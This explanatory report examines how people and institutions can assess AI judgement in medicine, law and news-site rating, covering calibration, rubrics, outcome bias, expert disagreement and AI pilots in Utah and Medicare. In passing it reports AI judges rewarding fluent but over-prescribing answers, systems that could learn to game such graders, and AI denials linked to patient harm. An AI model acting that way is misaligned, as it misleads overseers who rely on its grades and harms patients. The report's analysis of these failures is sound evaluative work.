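# How well people and institutions can assess AI judgement in high-stakes decisions

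## What is an AI judgement, and why is it hard to check?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in decisions about medical treatment, court cases, investments, research and public benefits. People can check some of their output against a known answer. Often, though, no answer is known when the decision is due, because the evidence supports more than one answer and no formula settles the question. A judgement is a conclusion or choice made in that situation. The judgements of doctors and magistrates were hard to check long before computers existed. AI systems now make judgements too, in very large numbers and with fluent written reasons for each.

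### Three outputs for one patient

Suppose a 78-year-old woman comes into hospital with a blocked bowel. She weighs 62 kilograms, and her doctor orders a drug at 5 milligrams per kilogram. If an AI system calculates the dose as 310 milligrams, a nurse with a calculator can confirm it in seconds.

The hospital also wants to know how likely she is to return within thirty days of discharge, and the system puts the chance at 20%. This is a prediction, a claim about a fact that will be settled later. Her case alone cannot prove the forecast wrong, because a 20% chance allows for either outcome. But if such forecasts are accurate, about 200 of every 1,000 patients who receive one should return, and the hospital can count how many do.

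Then the surgeon asks whether to operate now or give the bowel a few days to clear by itself, and the system recommends an operation. This recommendation is a judgement because it depends both on predictions, such as the patient's chance of surviving the anaesthetic, and on how they are weighed against each other. No later event will show whether it was right, because the patient may recover well from an operation she never needed or die after one that was her best chance.

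In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) formally distinguish prediction from judgement. A decision-maker picks an action *x* whose payoff *u(x, θ)* depends on *θ*, the unknown state of the world. A prediction gives a better estimate of how likely each state is. Judgement, in their sense, is the effort of working out *u*, which is what each action would be worth in each state. A bank may have an excellent estimate of the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, but it still has to decide how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer.

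Two people can share a perfect prediction and still choose differently because they value the outcomes differently, as a simplified version of the surgeon's choice shows. Let *p* be the chance that the blockage will not clear without surgery, *B* what the patient gains from an operation she needed, and *H* what she loses through one she did not need. Operating has the better expected result when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*). Suppose everyone accepts that *p* is 30%. If *B* is four times *H*, the threshold is 20% and the surgeon should operate. If *B* and *H* are equal, the threshold is 50% and the surgeon should wait.

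Medical Xpress (2016) reported a study in which a risk calculator made surgeons' predictions more accurate on average and less varied, but did not change how likely they were to recommend an operation.

In ordinary use, "judgement" covers more than determining payoffs. It also includes deciding which facts matter and how far to trust a doubtful scan. Agrawal and his co-authors assumed that only humans could determine the payoffs. Language models now write recommendations that include all these kinds of judgement, whether good or bad, and this is the first reason the recommendations are hard to check.

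### Stakes and roles

A decision is high-stakes when its errors cause serious harm or are hard to reverse. How much is at stake doesn't determine how easy a decision is to check. A tenfold error in a drug dose could kill a patient, but a second person can catch it with simple arithmetic. A decision to operate may be just as dangerous, and there is no similarly simple way to check it.

A flaw in an AI system can also harm patients in every hospital that has installed it, whereas a surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's own patients. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, propose that a change to a clinical AI system should need more evidence the greater the plausible harm and the more patients and decisions it affects. The evidence needed should also depend on how closely clinicians supervise the system and how fast they could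 undo the change.

An AI system can take part in a high-stakes decision as an adviser, a decider or a grader of other systems. An adviser leaves the choice to a person. *Man and machine* (2026) analyses a court setting in which the system makes predictions from recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history, and a judge, who may consider other things, decides on bail or prison. AI advice is already common in medicine. According to KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), surveys suggest that roughly half of US physicians use OpenEvidence, a free AI tool for clinical support, and 27% of adults in a KFF poll said they had used AI for questions about physical health.

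A decider acts without waiting for a person in the cases its operators have assigned to it. A grader assesses what other systems produce. These roles can overlap. An adviser is in practice a decider when nobody has time to question its advice. And if a hospital keeps whichever version of a system an AI grader scores highest, the grader's judgements will affect the care of later patients.

### What a language model produces

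Language models now do much of this work. A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it guess the next word, or piece of a word, and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its guesses. In use, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training makes it more likely to produce replies that people or automated graders rate highly, and correct solutions to problems with known answers.

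When a surgeon asks such a model about the woman with the blocked bowel, it may write two pages about her age, her scans and her heart before it recommends surgery. The model generates those pages by the same process as the recommendation. They can influence the recommendation, since each word depends on the words before it, but nothing guarantees that they record what led to it. A reader who finds the written reasons persuasive may therefore still not know why the model recommended surgery.

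*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that a language model's judgement is merely a linguistic prediction, made without evaluating truth or consequences, and that any defence the model generates is only more plausible text. The point about defence is hard to dispute for a model that only writes. The rest is a philosophical argument, which doesn't show whether a model that predicts words recommends the right operations most of the time. Finding that out requires evidence about the recommendations themselves.

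### The vocabulary of checking

Evidence of that kind usually starts from ground truth, an independently established right answer against which testers can score a judgement. Sometimes recorded outcomes provide it. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. It uses 21 facts known before the operation to predict death and complications. The hospitals had recorded which patients died or had complications, so the developers could compare every prediction with what happened.

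In other tasks experts have to supply the answer. For a model that reads photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, the reference was the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists on each image. Supplying a reference is harder for free text, because there is no single correct paragraph to compare the model's with. Abou Mrad and colleagues accept clinical review as the ground truth here, so the "truth" is itself a judgement by clinicians, who read the text against the source evidence and decide whether it is correct, complete and safe.

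Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right. If a system gives a hundred patients a 20% chance of readmission and about twenty come back, it is well calibrated at that level. Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart, here the patients who will return from those who will not. A system can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate. If 15% of a hospital's patients return, a program that gives every patient a 15% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to watch. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) also points out that a model that does well on average may be badly calibrated for particular groups.

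Testers often use a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer, when there is no outcome to count. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 realistic tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion is a statement that is true or false of the answer, with a weight between −10 and 10. An answer might gain ten points for including an essential point of law, and would lose some for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. The grader was an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against stated criteria. Testers use an AI judge when checking an answer requires interpretation. The dose calculation doesn't need one because a preset rule can check it.

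A rubric breaks one hard question into many easier ones, which together may not cover everything that matters. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) distinguishes competent evaluation from the question of what an organisation ought to care about. A system can correctly find that a proposal meets every criterion, but this doesn't show that the criteria were the right ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI-written clinic note that omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note would pass a rubric that has no line about follow-up instructions.

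### Four obstacles

The outcome of a judgement may become known late or never. A surgeon learns within days whether a patient survived an operation. Whether the operation was the right choice depends on how the patient lives over the following years, and by then other illnesses may have made its effects hard to isolate. Late or missing outcomes make it harder both to train experts and to test AI. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) relies on Kahneman and Klein's finding that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Long-range political forecasting lacks those conditions, and expert judgement tends to be unreliable there.

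Even a prompt outcome shows only the result of the option chosen. If the surgeon operates and the patient recovers, nobody sees what would have happened after a week of waiting. Sacks, one of the researchers behind the calculator study, complained that the tool estimated the risks of operating, when surgeons would also benefit from estimates of the risks and benefits of *not* operating. Randomised trials can show how the alternatives compare on average. For one common shoulder operation, trials found no significant improvement in pain or function over placebo surgery or treatment without surgery. But an average over trial patients doesn't show what would have happened to this particular patient under the other option.

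It is hard to check an AI judgement against expert opinion when experts themselves disagree widely. *Surgeon Perception of Risk and Benefit in the Decision to Operate* (2016) describes an online study in which 767 US surgeons read the same four cases, one of them a bowel obstruction. Depending on the case, between 49% and 85% would have operated. Their estimates of risk and benefit also varied, with even the narrowest range running from 4% to 100%, and differences in those estimates explained only 39% of the variation in decisions. The researchers had picked cases with no clear best treatment, so the figures are a poor guide to routine surgery, but these are the cases in which a surgeon is most likely to want a second opinion from an AI.

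The problem looks worse for the shoulder operation, because specialists disagreed despite having evidence from trials. In *Substantial Variation in Decision Making to Perform Subacromial Decompression Surgery*, Geurkink, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues (2023) gave Dutch specialists the same four scenarios. Between 4% and 25% would operate, depending on the scenario. Their median estimates of the chance of benefit were 70% to 79%, compared with 15% to 29% among those who would not operate. The groups in favour were small (two people in one scenario), and the trial evidence supported the majority. Such disagreement means that a test's answer key may depend on which experts the testers asked, even when some answers are better than others. Goldfarb and colleagues, who build automated graders from expert opinion, allow for what they call "reasonable pluralism" and pass such cases to a larger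 panel. As a last resort, the panel takes a majority vote, which provides a label to score against but does not resolve the disagreement.

The threshold in the surgeon's formula also depends on values, because it reflects how much the patient stands to gain and lose, and people weigh those things differently. *Risk taking propensity*, by Mackay, Clark and colleagues, examined when to give bowel surgery patients a temporary stoma, an opening in the abdomen that diverts waste while a join in the bowel heals. Surgeons were more inclined to take risks in general than patients and nurses were, yet they favoured the stoma at a significantly lower risk of a leak. The researchers suggest that surgeons feel personally responsible when a join leaks. None of the groups made an arithmetical mistake, and a better prediction of leaks would not bring them into agreement. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial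 Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) describes judgement as what people exercise when nobody can write the objective of a decision in code. In such cases, nobody can write the objective into an answer key for checking the machine's decisions either.

### Judgements that institutions have already delegated

Institutions have begun handing such judgements to AI anyway. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions and that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to its contract. The patient picks a medicine, answers some questions and pays $4. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians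 review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it.

An AI that handles prescription refills must judge whether the old prescription still suits the patient, even though the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page presents refills as safe, routine requests. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The state's medical licensing board asked for a suspension, and the AI office answered that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation in the first phase. The AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests by the end of September, according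 to company data that the broadcaster KUER published and Nonalgorithmic relays.

Doctronic claims 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Agreement is some evidence that the system follows normal practice, but it cannot reveal a bad prescription renewal that the doctors would also have approved. In the early results, the sample was small and the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah has started an independent review. In October, the state added pilots in areas such as acne care and postpartum physical therapy and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

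A more contentious case is Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It is using AI in six states to assess requests for prior authorisation, the approval that a provider needs before the insurer will pay for certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* adds that the vendors could keep up to 25% of the savings from each denial, and that Medicare's own actuary had warned about the incentive this created. Both publishers are critics of the programme. Because some requests may have deserved refusal,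 the number of denials alone does not show how many judgements were unsound. Finding out requires reviewing the patients' charts.

AI systems also grade text written by other AI systems, though this gets less publicity. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite one vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week. Clinicians cannot read that fast, so AI judges now grade such text, and development teams use the grades to decide which version of a system to deploy.

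Each of these cases raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the judgement is sound, meaning that it is well supported by what could be known at the time and that the way of reaching it would work well across similar cases. The second is whether the patient, the surgeon, a licensing board, a court or anyone else can tell if it is sound. For example, the advice to operate on the woman with the blocked bowel may be excellent even if her surgeon has no way to confirm it. Poor advice may also score highly on a rubric and come with two pages of convincing reasons.

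## What makes a judgement sound?

People can mean different things when they ask whether the advice to operate on a patient was sound. Her family may mean that she lived. A statistician may mean that the risks given in the advice are consistent with one another, and a senior surgeon may mean that they would have given the same advice. These standards usually agree. When they don't, an AI system may pass by one standard and fail by another, so whoever tests it has to choose between them.

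The psychologist Kenneth Hammond sorted standards for sound judgement into two kinds. Correspondence is the fit between a judgement and the facts, as when a system predicts that a patient will return to hospital and she does. Coherence is the fit of judgements with one another and with the rules of logic and probability. A person can meet one standard without the other. For example, a sailor may forecast storms well but give absurd reasons, and a conspiracy theorist may hold entirely false beliefs that support one another perfectly.

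### Good outcomes

Patients care about outcomes, and outcomes are hard to fake. If fewer patients die at one hospital than at others that treat similar people, its surgeons are probably deciding well, whatever reasons they give. The outcome of a single operation is much weaker evidence of good judgement.

Suppose an operation has a 90% chance of saving a patient and waiting has an 80% chance. The surgeon knows this and operates, but the patient dies. Another surgeon has a patient for whom an operation has a 30% chance and waiting has an 80% chance. He operates on a hunch without looking at the scan, and the patient recovers. Judged by results, the reckless surgeon did better. But if each made the same choice for 100 such patients, the careful surgeon would save about 90 and the reckless one about 30, while waiting would save about 80 in either group.

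Comparing two patients like the careful surgeon's, one who has the operation and one who waits, doesn't help much either. The operation looks better only if the patient who has it recovers and the one who waits dies, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. It looks worse if the reverse happens, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. The other 74% of the time, both patients have the same result, and an observer learns nothing about which choice was better.

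People judge decisions by single results, even when they already know the odds. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this bias with medical cases and gambles. In the first experiment, 20 students rated decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. If survivors could expect 15 more years, the operation offered 13.8 years on average, against 10 without it. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

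Seven of the eight students asked said that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too. The students may have suspected the physician of missing something, so Baron and Hershey turned to gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing to miss. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the thinking of a man who took the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

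The finding came from only twenty students, but it has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). They gave different people different outcomes, so that nobody could repeat an earlier answer. The gap between ratings after success and after failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large difference. It was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said that outcomes should not count.

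Baron and Hershey accept an outcome as fair evidence when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. After a space shuttle accident, for example, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody made a bad decision. People who rely on an AI system often can't see what led to its advice, so a bad result should make them examine the system more closely. Outcomes are also stronger evidence when they come from a series of similar decisions, where evaluators can use scoring rules (formulas that reward accurate probabilities) to measure how well the forecaster performs.

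### Coherence

Coherence is easier to check than outcomes because testers can do it immediately and without an answer key. If a system gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving and a 40% chance of dying, it has made a mistake whatever happens to her.

Some contradictions take arithmetic to find. In another of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman had a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and raise a false alarm in 20% of women without one. Out of 1,000 such women, 50 have the cancer and the X-ray finds 40 of them, but it also flags 190 of the 950 who don't have it. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 40 in 230 chance of cancer, or about 17%. Even a positive result falls short of the agreed threshold, so the test has drawbacks and no benefit. When no cancer turned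 up, students still rated the physician who ordered the test at 16.8 and the physician who skipped it at −1.0. People may prefer an incoherent judgement if they assess judgements by how responsible they sound.

AI systems can make some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. Cognitive biases are systematic distortions in human reasoning, such as letting an irrelevant number influence a later estimate. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 language models for eight cognitive biases, using more than 2.8 million responses, and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of judgement situations. These results are a reason for caution about the models, but they don't establish how much harm the biases would do in a real decision.

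Checks for coherence can find faults in a judgement, but coherence can't be the whole standard, because it is easy to be consistently wrong. A program that gives every surgical patient a 99% chance of survival and a 1% chance of death is coherent, but relying on it would send frail people to operations that kill them. An incoherent adviser can still be useful, as when a nurse gives percentages that don't add up to 100 but knows which patient is in danger.

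### Good reasons

Suppose a surgeon opens the wrong patient's file, sees a scan of a dying bowel and recommends an operation. By luck, her own patient needs one too. Her patient recovers, the recommendation is internally consistent, and every colleague agrees with it. Only someone who looks at how she reached it will find the mistake, and if the mistake comes from a habit, it will hurt a later patient. A sound judgement must therefore also be reached in a way that would work across similar cases.

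A judgement can be sound even when the judge cannot explain it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how they did it, the nurses at first could not say. The researchers then questioned them about particular incidents and drew out a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A hospital that acted only on warnings with stated reasons would have ignored some accurate early warnings.

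The opposite failure is poor advice with an excellent explanation. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with a measure of decision quality on a task that called for a sequence of interventions. The AI judge ranked the system with the worst decisions highest. That system prescribed too much, in fluent prose, and AI judges tend to reward long, confident answers. The result shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how common it is, because it comes from one task and one kind of AI judge, and the researchers wrote the answer key themselves.

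### Agreement with experts

When outcomes are slow to appear and reasons are hard to extract, assessors usually fall back on asking whether competent people would judge the same way. This works well in some trades. Firefighters know which of their colleagues would have stopped a fire from spreading, and Kahneman and Klein note that researchers who study experts at work rely mainly on peers' opinions of this kind to decide who is an expert.

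Peers can also admire the wrong person. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease he predicted. Colleagues who judged him by his record would have called him a brilliant diagnostician. An AI system that learned to agree with him would have made the same mistake he did.

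Whether a panel of experts can substitute for a right answer depends on how its members became experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying flawed intuition, while Klein had spent much of his studying the successes of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them.

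A burning building gives signs before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires, so both conditions hold. Long experience and a good education cannot make up for a lack of regularity. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts, in which highly educated specialists were no better at long-term forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. The typhoid physician had a different problem, because he worked in what psychologists call a wicked environment, where people learn the wrong lessons from experience.

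People disagree about which professions meet the conditions. Goldfarb and colleagues, whose company builds expert-based tests of AI, suggest that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet them. But James Shanteau, in a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein summarise, listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers, along with stockbrokers and psychiatrists. Livestock judges, test pilots and accountants did well. Physicians and nurses appeared on both lists because they were expert at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think professional skill is normally uneven in this way. If so, a tester who wants to rely on experts has to ask whether they are skilled at the exact task, because their job title is weak evidence of that.

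Confidence cannot replace the two conditions as evidence that a judgement is sound. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often feel sure because their information is consistent, even if it is scant and redundant. They cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or bias.

### Does an AI's training meet the two conditions?

Some systems clearly have a sound basis for their judgements. The surgical risk calculator learned from more than 1.4 million patients, for whom hospitals had recorded any deaths and complications. Facts such as a patient's age are valid cues to those outcomes, and the developers had far more cases than any surgeon could see in a lifetime.

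A language model's training is harder to classify because it has several stages with different kinds of feedback. In the first stage, the model predicts the next piece of a text and immediately gets an exact correction. It gets more practice than any human reader, and written language is full of regularities. But the correction is based only on the text, so if a published account says that a patient did well because of an operation, the model learns to predict that sentence whether or not the operation was the reason. Surgeons have published much of what they know, so the model can learn a great deal of it from text, along with their mistaken beliefs.

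Later training on problems with known answers comes closer to what Kahneman and Klein had in mind. In mathematics or programming, a checker can reliably reward correct solutions, but no such checker exists for whether to operate on a frail patient, so developers have to rely on ratings from people or AI judges. Ratings can create a wicked environment. If developers trained a system on the scores of an AI judge like the one in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, the system would get steady, prompt feedback, but it would learn to write well-worded answers that over-prescribe.

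*Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) argues that language models do well in stable settings with clear feedback and struggle in "wicked" ones, where conditions change and feedback is unclear. One of its examples is a shop's chatbot that can find navy blue shirts but can't tell whether a customer who leaves right after seeing its recommendations is dissatisfied, distracted or undecided. This example doesn't show much about machines in particular, since a human assistant who saw only a closed chat window couldn't tell either. The feedback doesn't show why the customer left, and more feedback of the same kind wouldn't either.

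The soundness of an AI's judgement varies between systems and, within one model, between tasks. The same model may have had excellent practice at spotting dangerous drug combinations but almost no practice with accurate feedback at deciding when an operation is worth the risk. It may sound equally confident about both.

### Simple rules and noisy experts

Even experts with good practice may be worse than a simple formula at combining what they know. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical rules at forecasting outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the rules were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

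Later reviews support Meehl, though the average margin is modest. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas almost always matched or beat human judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

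These studies compared how well people and formulas predict outcomes. The formulas estimated things like who would reoffend. They were not used to judge whether a treatment was worth its side effects, and they depended on people to decide which facts to record. The studies undermine the belief that an experienced person, looking at the whole case, will weigh those facts better than a fixed equation.

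Part of the reason is that people don't weigh them consistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians read patients' personality test profiles and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg worked out the equation that best reproduced their judgements from the test's 11 scales. He then tested both the clinicians and their equations on new cases. The equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Such an equation contains no knowledge that the clinician lacks, but it applies the clinician's own weights without lapses.

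In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word noise for unwanted scatter in judgements that ought to be the same. Bias is the error that the judgements share on average. When people estimate a quantity, the two add up to the total error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a patient's risk of dying in an operation is 20%, and five surgeons estimate it at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Their average is 30%, so the bias is 10 points and its square is 100. The noise term is the average squared distance of the five estimates from their own average, which is 200. Adding the two gives a mean squared error of 300. A program that estimates 30% every time has the same bias and no noise, so its mean squared error is 100, a third of the surgeons', even though it is wrong about every such patient.

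People can detect noise in judgements even when they don't know the right answer. They can see that the five surgeons disagree by up to 40 points, but they can't see the surgeons' bias until they learn that the true risk is 20%. If a hospital replaces the surgeons' estimates with one consistent program, it removes the noise but keeps the bias, and it loses the disagreement that would have made people suspicious.

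### Knowing when to withhold judgement

Sound judgement sometimes means declining to judge. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an abnormal situation among the signs of real expertise. A surgeon who says she has never seen such a case and calls a specialist may show better judgement than a colleague who guesses correctly.

In principle, an adviser should refer a case when *eL* > *c*, where *e* is the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of passing the case to someone who will get it right. If the loss from a wrong prescription is 50 times the cost of a physician's review, the adviser should refer every case with more than a 2% chance of error.

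If this standard didn't count the consequences of not answering, a system that never answered would score well because it made no errors, even though it would be useless. Declining to answer also isn't always neutral. When a bowel is losing its blood supply, an adviser who withholds judgement is in effect advising a delay that may kill the patient.

The rule also requires a decent estimate of *e*, and people are bad at knowing when their intuitions are unreliable. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* goes further, claiming that language models have only "forced confidence", whereas people can monitor their own errors to some extent. Even if that is true of a model by itself, developers can build a system around the model that withholds judgement when the model would not. The prescription system in Utah sent 28% of requests to a physician, but it is harder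 to establish whether those were the requests that needed one.

### Similar verdicts by different routes

People still disagree about how much the method matters once the answers are good. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tried to examine method and answers separately. They chose a task that experts had already done, judging whether news websites are reliable.

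The researchers mainly compared the models with NewsGuard, whose staff rate news outlets on matters such as accuracy, corrections and openness about ownership. They used 2,286 English-language sites, of which NewsGuard had rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable. They gave the text of each homepage to six language models from 2024 and early 2025, without examples or a definition of reliability. Each model gave a verdict, placed the site on a political scale and listed keywords to explain its answers.

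The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did less well on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected about a third of them. The models rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers attribute this to associations in the training text, where extremist rhetoric and misinformation occur together, and they don't infer that the models hold political views.

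Loru and colleagues repeated the task with only the web address. They measured performance with an F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for a perfect result. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the page and 0.78 without it. GPT-4o mini's score barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore have been relying largely on memory of a site's reputation rather than assessing its page.

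In a second experiment, 50 Italian adults with no training in fact-checking followed the same steps as a system built on another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The people and the system each picked five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both nearly always put factual accuracy first. The system also consistently placed openness about ownership in its top three, but people rarely chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

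Loru and colleagues warn of *epistemia*, the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. One of them, Walter Quattrociocchi, illustrates it in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026) with an imagined doctor who has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports. The doctor's explanations might still sound persuasive, but patients who learned this would lose something essential to their trust.

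The experiments support a narrower claim than this. The models' verdicts resembled the experts', but the 50 volunteers' verdicts did not. On the 27 sites that both the system and the volunteers assessed, the system rejected 77% of those the volunteers accepted. The difference in criteria is therefore between one system and a group of people it often disagreed with. Nobody asked NewsGuard's staff to rank the six criteria, but the researchers observe that the system's list looks closer to NewsGuard's criteria than the volunteers' list does, since NewsGuard checks for openness about ownership. The system also chose its criteria before it read anything on the site, so the ones it listed as important may not be the ones that affected its verdict.

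### When the route matters

Defenders of AI judgement can reply that human judges often can't report their cues either. Kahneman and Klein say that researchers cannot expect decision-makers to explain their decisions accurately, and the neonatal nurses were spotting infections before anyone knew which cues they were using. Meehl's rules are an even better example for the defence, because applying an equation with 11 weights involves no understanding of patients or psychosis. If sound judgement required understanding, hospitals would have to replace their risk calculators with less accurate guesses.

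These replies seem right for familiar cases. But people had good grounds for trusting the nurses and the equations. Blood tests showed that the nurses' warnings were right, and researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital. Psychologists tested the equations on new patients whose outcomes they knew. Anyone can also read an equation's weights and see what it leaves out. A language model's stated criteria don't provide this access, because they may not be the ones that produced its answer.

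A good track record is evidence only about cases like those in the record. Some of the cues the nurses used to detect infection in newborns were the opposite of the signs in adults. An AI system that learned from adult patients could have an outstanding record on adult wards and still mistake a newborn's signs of infection for signs of health. Its past results wouldn't reveal this problem, but someone who knew which signs it relied on could see it before the system was used on newborns.

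The same goes for news sites. Suppose one system judges a site by its reputation and another by checking its articles, and for years both rate it reliable. Then a propagandist buys the site and keeps the name. The system that checks the articles may detect the change, but the one that relies on reputation can't until other people have written about it.

Method also matters when people have a reason to exploit it. The models in Loru and colleagues' study linked unreliable sites with politically charged words such as "deep state", and two of them linked reliable sites with "local news". If such words influence the verdict, a dishonest publisher can get a better rating by adopting a calm tone and covering the local council. A high overall score can also hide a method that is unfair to one group, as happened with the rejected right-leaning sites.

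Many high-stakes decisions are partly unfamiliar. The woman with the blocked bowel may have a combination of illnesses her surgeon has never seen. When a calculator is built from the records of 393 hospitals, its developers can at least count the patients like her in the data. For most language models, her surgeon cannot find out how many such cases were in the training data, or whether anyone recorded what happened to those patients.

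## What can outcomes show?

Once a hospital knows which patients came back, it can score a system's forecasts about them. Testers most often use the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over many forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability of an event and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

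Suppose two systems forecast readmission for the same 100 patients, 50 of whom return. The first gives every patient a 50% chance, so each forecast is off by 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.25. The second gives 50 patients an 80% chance, and 40 of them return. It gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of them return. Its forecasts are off by 0.2 for 80 patients and by 0.8 for the other 20, so its average squared error is 0.16.

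Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell patients apart. To separate the two qualities, testers group the forecasts by stated probability and split the score:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the share of that group who return. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share of all patients who return. Uncertainty depends only on that overall share, *b*, and equals *b*(1 − *b*), or 0.25 here. A third system might sort the patients into the same groups as the second but give probabilities that are too extreme, 95% and 5%.

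| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everybody | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 95% or 5%, same groups | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

The hospital can correct the third system's forecasts by reading "95%" as 80% and "5%" as 20%, but it can't correct the first system's forecasts, because they contain no information about who will return.

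The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but says *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Counting correct guesses gives no such incentive, because "51%" and "99%" both count as a yes.

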